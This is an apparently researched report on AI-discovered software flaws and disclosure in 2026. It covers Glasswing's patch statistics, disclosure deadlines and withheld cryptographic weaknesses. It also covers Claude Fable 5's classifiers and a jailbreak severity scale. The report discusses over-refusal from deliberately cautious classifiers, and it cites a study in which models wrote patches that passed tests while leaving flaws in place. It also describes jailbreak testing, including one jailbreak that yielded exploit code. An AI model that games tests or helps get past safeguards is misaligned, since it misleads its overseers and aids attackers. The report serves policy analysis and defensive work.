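In August, Anthropic found a way to help more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from letting people steer a model themselves. A product that uses Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a suggested patch or a security alert is much harder to misuse. Anthropic began offering its business customers scans that work this way and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. If the hospital with its own software can pay, this serves it better than anything in the April plan.

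On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the highest tier of its general scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* limits that tier to 25 users per organisation, and the US government helps to review every application. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run work like Glasswing, but in October it was still running the programme itself.

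## Reporting and repairing the flaws that AI finds

By late May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By 2 November, they had patched 629 of 5,087. The patched share fell from 14% to 12%, and the number of unpatched flaws grew from 455 to 4,458, although the later figures also include minor flaws.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

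Claude found possible flaws in the Firefox browser faster than people could check and report them. Anthropic describes how a researcher reproduced one of the first flaws in the latest version of Firefox, and how two colleagues then confirmed it. The team sent a report to Mozilla, which makes the browser, with a description and a proposed patch that Claude had written and the team had checked. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. A Mozilla researcher got in touch and soon encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each finding.

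Mozilla has staff who can sort through a pile of crashes. Many open-source projects have a few volunteers, so Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings first. The firms reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard, and on 2 November Anthropic gave these:

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
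|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw from Claude, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that the outside firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 directly from Anthropic, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
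| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainer released a fix |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the whole process. Anthropic also has a backlog of confirmed flaws that it has lacked the capacity to report. The backlog is smaller than the difference of about 4,100 between the confirmed and reported totals in the table, because only the confirmed total includes repeats.

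Anthropic states in its policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed the findings it reports. Yet 63% of the reports went to maintainers without being checked by the outside firms, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, as Mozilla did, but Anthropic does not say how many.

Anthropic publishes a ledger alongside the totals, with one entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainer, and the project's name once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check the published details against the fingerprint. The entries revealed so far include flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL.

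### 217 fixed, or 629

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, went through the ledger's 7,349 entries and set aside 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that, of the remaining flaws, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report 193. Infosecurity, the magazine that published the article on 11 November, had asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply by then.

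Garrity's VulnCheck article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), calls the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

Garrity's figure of 217 is correct but undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of numbers, points out that the figure covers only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw that a maintainer has since patched, including those whose maintainers never answered the report. Maintainers had repaired about one reported flaw in eight by Anthropic's count and one in 23 by Garrity's, both poor results for a project meant to get software repaired.

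Dividing either number by the 37,966 candidates makes little sense, because a maintainer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. Both numbers also exclude repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. These repairs may be the larger part of the project's results. In May Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

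Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 duplicates therefore don't support Garrity's further inference that other people were finding and fixing the same bugs while Anthropic's reports waited.

Many of these repeats had already gone out to maintainers, which does reflect badly on Anthropic. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. A month later, after removing repeats and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225 direct reports. If the two figures describe the same reports, about a third of the bulk reports should not have been sent.

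VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and knew of attackers using only two of them. Garrity also concluded from this that these flaws are of little use to attackers. At the usual exploitation rate of about 1.4%, one would expect six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, since it aims to repair flaws before attackers learn of them. As KIberblick notes, VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ends the article with an advertisement, which may explain the article's tone better than the numbers do.

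### What the reports cost maintainers

Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate applies only to findings that the outside firms reviewed. It includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic counts them because it relies on the firms' verdicts, and it recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure.

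Maintainers can see a much higher rate of false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of them: 19 rejected as not being vulnerabilities, six confirmed as low-severity and nine not yet assessed. So about three-quarters of the 25 assessed reports were false alarms. Curl is an extreme case because auditors have searched it so thoroughly, but its maintainers had to investigate all 25 to learn that none was serious.

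Severity ratings also add to maintainers' work. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The security contractors in Anthropic's April sample agreed with the model's exact rating 89% of the time. Contractors may judge a flaw by what it could do in principle, whereas maintainers know how people use the program. Maintainers also rate only some of the flaws, so the 91.5% and 51.3% figures may not cover the same ones. In any case, a maintainer who finds that half the high or critical ratings are wrong will soon stop using them to decide what to read first.

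The reports have still become much more useful, as maintainers of Linux and curl had noticed by April. Some of the findings are important. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* describes a flaw, since repaired, that could have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a genuine bank. Good reports may add to the strain because they are harder to ignore than junk.

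Anthropic responded to the bottleneck with OSS Scanner, announced on 8 October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that sign up get free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and their maintainers sort the results themselves. Garrity objects that this moves the work of checking onto the people Glasswing promised to help. That is true, but maintainers have to ask for the scans, and one who knows the code can often dismiss a false alarm faster than a contractor can. Sending unchecked findings to projects that had not agreed to receive them would be much worse.

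KIberblick runs its own scanner and checks every finding before reporting it. The site says that maintainers have repaired the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This suggests that maintainers can repair most reported flaws when the reports arrive slowly and with proof. But the sample is small and the site chose which 15 projects to scan, so the result doesn't prove that checking alone explains the repair rate.

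Some maintainers have begun changing their reporting rules. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This ends the private waiting period for those flaws. Attackers can read the reports too, but curl no longer has to keep hundreds of minor flaws secret, and other people can help sort the reports.

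AI also strains bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports, usually more for severe flaws. These programmes worked partly because a good report took days of skilled work, which limited the number submitted. A model can produce reports with little effort, but someone still has to check each one. People running similar models on the same code will also find the same bugs, so a programme that pays only the first finder will have to reject more duplicates. If payment depends on severity, inflated ratings lead to more disputes. OpenAI avoids adding to this load by generally not taking part in bounties.

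### Patches that don't repair

Many Glasswing partners also let the models write the patches, but the evidence on how well this works is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six recent, complex flaws. Both models had the looser safeguards that their developers offer to vetted defenders. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved.

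Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Sometimes they subtly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause such problems or hide a flaw than to fix it.

Six difficult flaws are a small and unrepresentative sample, and the researchers gave the models incomplete or incorrect information in some trials. Simple bugs are probably easier to fix, and both companies have released stronger models since. But a partial fix is dangerous because users believe they are safe and the published change shows an attacker where to look. Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch from its commercial scanning product, which is sensible but leaves the work with the same scarce people.

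### More recorded flaws, more exploited ones

The flaws that Anthropic finds are a small part of a much larger increase. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, which counted 93,450 published CVE entries as of 9 November, attributes most of the surge to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

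Clubic also reported that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. A constant share may sound reassuring, but it means that the number of exploited flaws grows as fast as the total:

*exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited*

In round numbers, 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The share would have to fall to 0.7% for the number to stay at 700. It could have fallen that far, because models find many obscure bugs that attackers have no reason to use. Exploits that are easier to write may have pushed the share back up, but the figures don't establish that.

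Twice as many exploited flaws means that a company's security staff have about twice as many urgent patches to install, besides many more that will turn out not to matter. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to get ready for a wave of patches that will address decades of neglected maintenance. More exploited flaws doesn't have to mean proportionally more harm, because one flaw like React2Shell can affect more organisations than hundreds of lesser ones.

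Since attackers use only about one flaw in 70, an organisation that can't install every fix at once should prioritise. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends starting with a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use. It then suggests ranking the rest by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a daily estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. CVSS Base scores don't include this likelihood.

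### Two disclosure policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both report flaws privately first, but they give maintainers very different amounts of time.

| | Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None |
| Extra time | 14 days on request, if a fix is progressing | As long as OpenAI agrees |
| If the maintainer doesn't answer | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline | May publish, or tell a government agency or response team |
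| Before sending | A human researcher generally confirms the finding | A security engineer reviews every report |

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) normally requires the vendor's explicit consent before OpenAI publishes a flaw. The exceptions are broad, and OpenAI decides for itself when they apply. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest.

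OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains the lack of a fixed date by predicting that models will find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may need longer collaboration to repair properly. That describes the maintainers' situation in 2026 quite well. But Schneier's old argument about vendors applies directly here, and without a date outsiders can't tell when a repair is late.

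Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* combines stricter deadlines with several promises to maintainers. Anthropic labels reports that come from AI, includes a suggested patch when it has one, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. It usually accepts the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity. Maintainers often rate flaws lower than Claude does, so this could give many of them a deadline of 45 days instead of 30.

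Because the rules change on 1 January 2027, a critical flaw that Anthropic reports on 31 December 2026 has a deadline of 31 March, while one reported the next day has a deadline of 31 January. The maintainers with thousands of older reports still open will therefore receive new ones that come due before the old ones.

It is unclear whether Anthropic will keep to its dates. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had not revealed by the 90-day limit, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Publishing the ten on time could have exposed users who had no patch. But if deadlines regularly pass without consequences, vendors will take them less seriously.

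### The case against long deadlines

A private waiting period protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that another finder has a 10% chance of discovering a given flaw in any 30 days. The chance over 90 days is then 27% (1 − 0.9³). If better models raise the 30-day chance to 30%, the 90-day chance becomes 66% (1 − 0.7³). Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would then reduce the chance of rediscovery during the wait by 36 percentage points, compared with 17 points at the 10% rate.

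Some of the others who find the same flaw will be attackers. When writing an exploit took weeks, defenders had some time to repair a flaw even after an attacker found it, but attackers with a good model now need much less time.

Both points support a short deadline if a fix can be ready by then. If it can't, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker in order to prevent a few from finding it on their own. This is common, since 88% of the reported flaws in the ledger are unpatched. A shorter deadline makes most sense for a vendor like Microsoft, which can evidently repair over a thousand flaws in a month. For a volunteer project with forty open reports, it might mainly result in forty public, unrepaired flaws.

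The shorter limits announced by Anthropic and Project Zero apply to both kinds of maintainer, though Anthropic softens its limits by offering extra time and an agreed pace. Money for repairs may help volunteers more. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security is partly meant for repairs, but the credits pay for the use of a model, and there is a shortage of people who can judge whether its output is correct.

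Sharing information earlier with other defenders can also reduce the risk of a long wait. At first, Glasswing's partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed the terms in May so that partners may share findings and tools with regulators, industry groups, maintainers or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

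Developers can usually fix a flaw in one program by sending out a patch, but a weakness in cryptography is harder to repair. The encryption that protects messages, payments and passwords depends on mathematical problems that experts believe nobody can solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds a faster way to solve one of these problems, every product that relies on it becomes weaker at once, even if its programmers made no mistakes. Developers then have to replace the algorithm everywhere, which usually takes years.

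Governments had already begun one such replacement, because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. The US standards agency NIST has chosen new algorithms, known as post-quantum cryptography, that are meant to resist such a machine. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These problems seem hard even for a quantum computer.

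On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain problems about lattices with extra structure. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. The papers include computer-checked proofs.

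A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised everyone to continue the move to post-quantum standards. On 3 December, NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Cryptographers normally handle new attacks this way. Outsiders were able to judge the attack's limits and advise users within days because Anthropic published the results in full.

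The second disclosure took the opposite course. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the change to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same night.

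The NSA described a "significant threat", but its joint statement with two other federal bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not at first reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the main danger is to information that must stay secret for a long time. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later, and changing the encryption next year won't protect what they have already copied.

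Britain's NCSC provided some outside confirmation when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called it "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

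In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

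### For and against withholding

Publishing the methods could let attackers read traffic or forge signatures on systems that nobody can replace quickly. Users don't need the details to act, because the replacement already exists and the advice to install it is the same whichever algorithm is weak. Culp made this argument about worms in 2001, and it is stronger here because the repair takes years instead of an afternoon. Schneier's main reason for publishing is that it forces a reluctant vendor to write a patch, but that hardly applies when the new standards are ready.

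The companies add that testing their models early gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to do the research but a weaker one to keep the results secret, because it implies that adversaries may soon have them anyway. The companies themselves note that there are laboratories outside the United States. If two laboratories made such discoveries within months of each other, a third could too.

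Secrecy also makes the advice harder to follow. A hospital or a bank may have thousands of systems and the budget to change a few hundred this year. If it knew which algorithms were weak, it could start with the systems that use them. Otherwise it has to treat every system as urgent or rely on rumours. Some people with a lot to lose acted quickly. Tsai quotes a report that the owners of four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, moved their coins to safer addresses within hours of the warning, though their reasons are unknown.

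The Rupture Brief, a small news site, objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Even if the NSA acts in good faith, it has conflicting interests, because it gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks and could gain from a weakness that other countries have not repaired. It issued a public warning, which counts against the idea that it wanted to keep the weakness secret. But the companies are withholding the discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the government knew before it warned anyone.

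Independent experts outside government can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, either. The lattice panel shows how useful such a check can be. The companies could let a similar group examine these findings in confidence and publish only its judgement of the urgency. The NCSC, which had not made the discovery itself, provided a partial check. British officials agreed that there was no immediate threat, according to a report that Tsai quotes. But the NCSC is also a government agency, and Whitehouse would not give outsiders the details needed to check that judgement.

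Withholding the methods seems right for now, but the arguments for and against withholding the names of the algorithms are much more evenly balanced. Publishing the names would help defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also show every capable research group where to search, and a group with a strong model might not need much more.

Anthropic and OpenAI set no deadline for publishing the details of these weaknesses. But they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish the most critical systems sooner.

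## Claude Fable 5 and the grading of requests and jailbreaks

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that look for dangerous hacking requests, and a small group of vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, without those classifiers. Anthropic had to decide which requests were too dangerous for the public version and how seriously to take each report that someone had got past the classifiers. It published its rules for requests and a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in early July, after the US government lifted the export controls that had taken both models offline.

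### One model, two products

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers also divert most questions about biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one).

The weaker model is a tolerable substitute for defenders looking for flaws, since it scored not far below the Mythos models in Anthropic's crash tests. The Mythos models have a much larger lead at writing exploits, and Anthropic most wants to divert requests for exploits.

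Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News, a security news site, pointed out that this figure includes correct fallbacks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm must be lower. But the figure is an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about security. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, could trigger the classifiers much more often.

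Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which it defines as any prompt, script or scaffold that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours. Other outside testers found none on long tasks, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Quartz (2026) reported that all the testing, including the US government's, totaled thousands of hours. One partner also sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

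A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, and a state or a large criminal group can put in many more. Public techniques are also the easiest for a developer to train against. AISI's partial success is probably the most informative of these results, because it suggests that a skilled team with more time might have fully succeeded. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

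For this purpose, Anthropic retains all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud service. It promises to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after that period unless an investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer, and not to train on it. The drawback is that a business has to let Anthropic hold a copy of any confidential code it sends.

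### Four classes of request

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, testing payment or industrial systems, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Professionals do this daily, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
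| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Use tends towards defence | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to a break-in | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow all |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. For example, a company may want to know whether an intruder could get past its security software. Anthropic still blocks these requests because the techniques can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

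Whether a request in the high-risk class is legitimate depends on who is asking, and Anthropic can't determine that from the wording. It therefore blocks the whole class for the public and allows these requests only from users it has vetted.

The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malware. Anthropic says that other classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it considers others harmless. The gap is worth watching because Murray and colleagues estimated that AI increased expected harm most in their scenario of an amateur sending fraudulent emails.

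### Flaws that other models can find

Anthropic applies the idea of uplift to individual requests, so whether a search for flaws counts as high or low risk depends on what other companies' models can do. If a widely available model would find the same flaw, blocking Fable 5 barely slows an attacker, who can use the other model, and it deprives defenders of a chance to fix the flaw. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, a block may be the only thing that stops an attacker from finding it.

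This principle is sensible but hard for a classifier to apply, because nobody knows what a search will find until the model has done it. Anthropic's classifiers can examine answers as well as requests, which helps, but they would still have to estimate whether another model could have found the same flaw.

The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a stronger model, because more flaws then count as low risk. One careless developer can therefore loosen the rules for others. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor's release. Anthropic does not extend the exception for low-risk flaws to exploits. It blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches.

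### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, which overlaps heavily with the low-risk class.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 10,000 cyber requests are dangerous. A classifier that blocks only the clear cases might stop 90 of them, along with 100 harmless requests. A more cautious setting might stop 99, along with 1,500 harmless requests. The cautious setting lets through one dangerous request instead of ten, but it sends 1,400 more harmless requests to the weaker model. That can be worthwhile if a single dangerous answer could do great damage, and Anthropic set a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

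The margin also limits what many jailbreaks achieve. A jailbreak that gets just past the classifier usually reaches only the harmless requests in the margin, and Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests.

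Anthropic put the report that led to the June suspension in the minor category. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

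The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging, so the 5% figure from the launch may now be too low. Many security professionals were already frustrated. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and being handed over to Opus 4.8. Anthropic can shrink a margin once it has better classifiers, as it has in biology, where it reports far fewer false alarms than at launch.

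### Judging the content instead of the stated purpose

Anthropic's four classes are mostly lists of activities. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) had proposed in February that developers score each request on its technical content and ignore the user's stated purpose. Most of the researchers worked at Irregular, the company that later tested Astra.

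In one test, three leading models received two requests to collect passwords from a company's cloud storage and delete the logs. All three refused one version and complied with the other purely because the opening words differed. An attacker can claim a legitimate purpose as easily as a bank that really has one.

Under their proposal, a reviewer estimates five things about a request:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out;
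- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much expertise the answer would contain;
- how far it would help a defender;
- how often legitimate users ask for such things.

The examples for the first of these start with checking a program for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack. Finding security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits as well contributes a lot. A user who also wants the model to find targets and attack them is asking it to do nearly all the work.

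Linder and colleagues assess the possible harm from a single answer but add up the defensive benefit across all users. Their reason is that a few capable attackers cause most of the damage, while the benefits to defenders are spread over many people.

Both approaches give little weight to what users claim about themselves. Anthropic's high-risk class depends on who is asking, but Anthropic wants to verify this rather than take the user's word for it. The February proposal makes finer distinctions, so a developer could allow one penetration-testing request and refuse another. However, each developer chooses its own cutoff for refusing requests, and the scores rest on expert judgement.

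Neither set of rules can do much about an attacker who splits a job into small, innocent-looking requests. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this, citing GTG-1002, and say that developers also need controls that work across requests. Anthropic's 30 days of records are one such control.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the Amazon report appeared, developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

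A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output at the level of an expert | Output that existing tools could provide |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to get from the technique to a real attack | Works on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
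| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public | Months of specialist work |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak that produces excellent exploits, but only for someone very good at prompting, would rate high on the first and low on the second. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker then needs an expert to pick out the parts that work. GTG-1002's operators had this problem when Claude gave them passwords that did not work.

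The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or famous it is.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication. On a logarithmic scale,

*log(a × b) = log a + log b*

so adding points amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, as Murray and colleagues do with attempts, success rates and damage. Anthropic says its scale is logarithmic only "in spirit", and nobody has measured what a point on any axis is worth.

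A simple sum can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes ties with one that scores 1 on all four. The first might be a secret technique that yields one devastating exploit, and the second a mildly useful trick.

Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum that reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it if a jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with other jailbreaks makes it more dangerous. This restriction is useful because a company grading jailbreaks of its own product looks better when the level is low. However, the company can still choose low scores on the four axes used to calculate the level.

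### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging component used by a huge number of programs. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool or model could do. The jailbreak gets a higher level because it gives the attacker a capability unavailable elsewhere.

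If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. The flaw is well known and scanners already detect it, so the attacker gains no capability. The same finding would have been a capability gain before other tools could detect the flaw.

Log4Shell still has a CVSS Base score of 10.0, because CVSS describes what an attacker can do with the flaw, whereas CJS describes what the jailbreak adds. A CJS level therefore needs a date, since a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it if a rival releases a better model.

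By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would score at or near zero if Anthropic is right that weaker models can find the same few flaws. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, when it badly wanted its models back online. The comparison also doesn't prove that the technique could never unlock anything harder. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but a government official would probably want someone else to test that before accepting a CJS-0.

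### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber supports a common scale but worries that organisations will misuse it as they misused CVSS. For years, the US government set repair deadlines by CVSS score, even though a Base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since moved to a method that considers more of the circumstances. Similarly, none of the CJS axes measures whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. Anthropic does mention active use in its description of the worst cases, and it promises to start deploying countermeasures for these as soon as it confirms the severity.

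The newsletter also recommends that the scale reflect where the model is running. A jailbroken model with control of a company's servers could do far more damage than a jailbroken customer-service chatbot. This difference matters a great deal when an outsider manipulates a model that someone else has connected to their own systems, but less for the misuse that CJS mainly addresses, in which the attacker opens an account and supplies the tools.

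Resilient Cyber's third objection is that AI companies shouldn't own the scale that others use to judge their products. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security and is developing AIVSS, its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of AIVSS, but so are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the objection is sound regardless of the writer's affiliation.

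A dispute in launch week shows why outside grading would help. A well-known hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes such claims harder to judge, since a screenshot of a worrying answer might show that model's output instead of Fable 5's.

Independent testers can also measure safeguards by what it costs to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes a test that used identical conditions to try to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers could not reliably break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Outsiders can check a price more easily than a score for "ease of weaponization".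 But a price doesn't measure how useful the jailbroken model is to an attacker, and a cheap jailbreak of a weak model may be worth very little.

### Where to report a jailbreak

A severity scale is of limited use if the people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this is normally the case. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes, where they have them.

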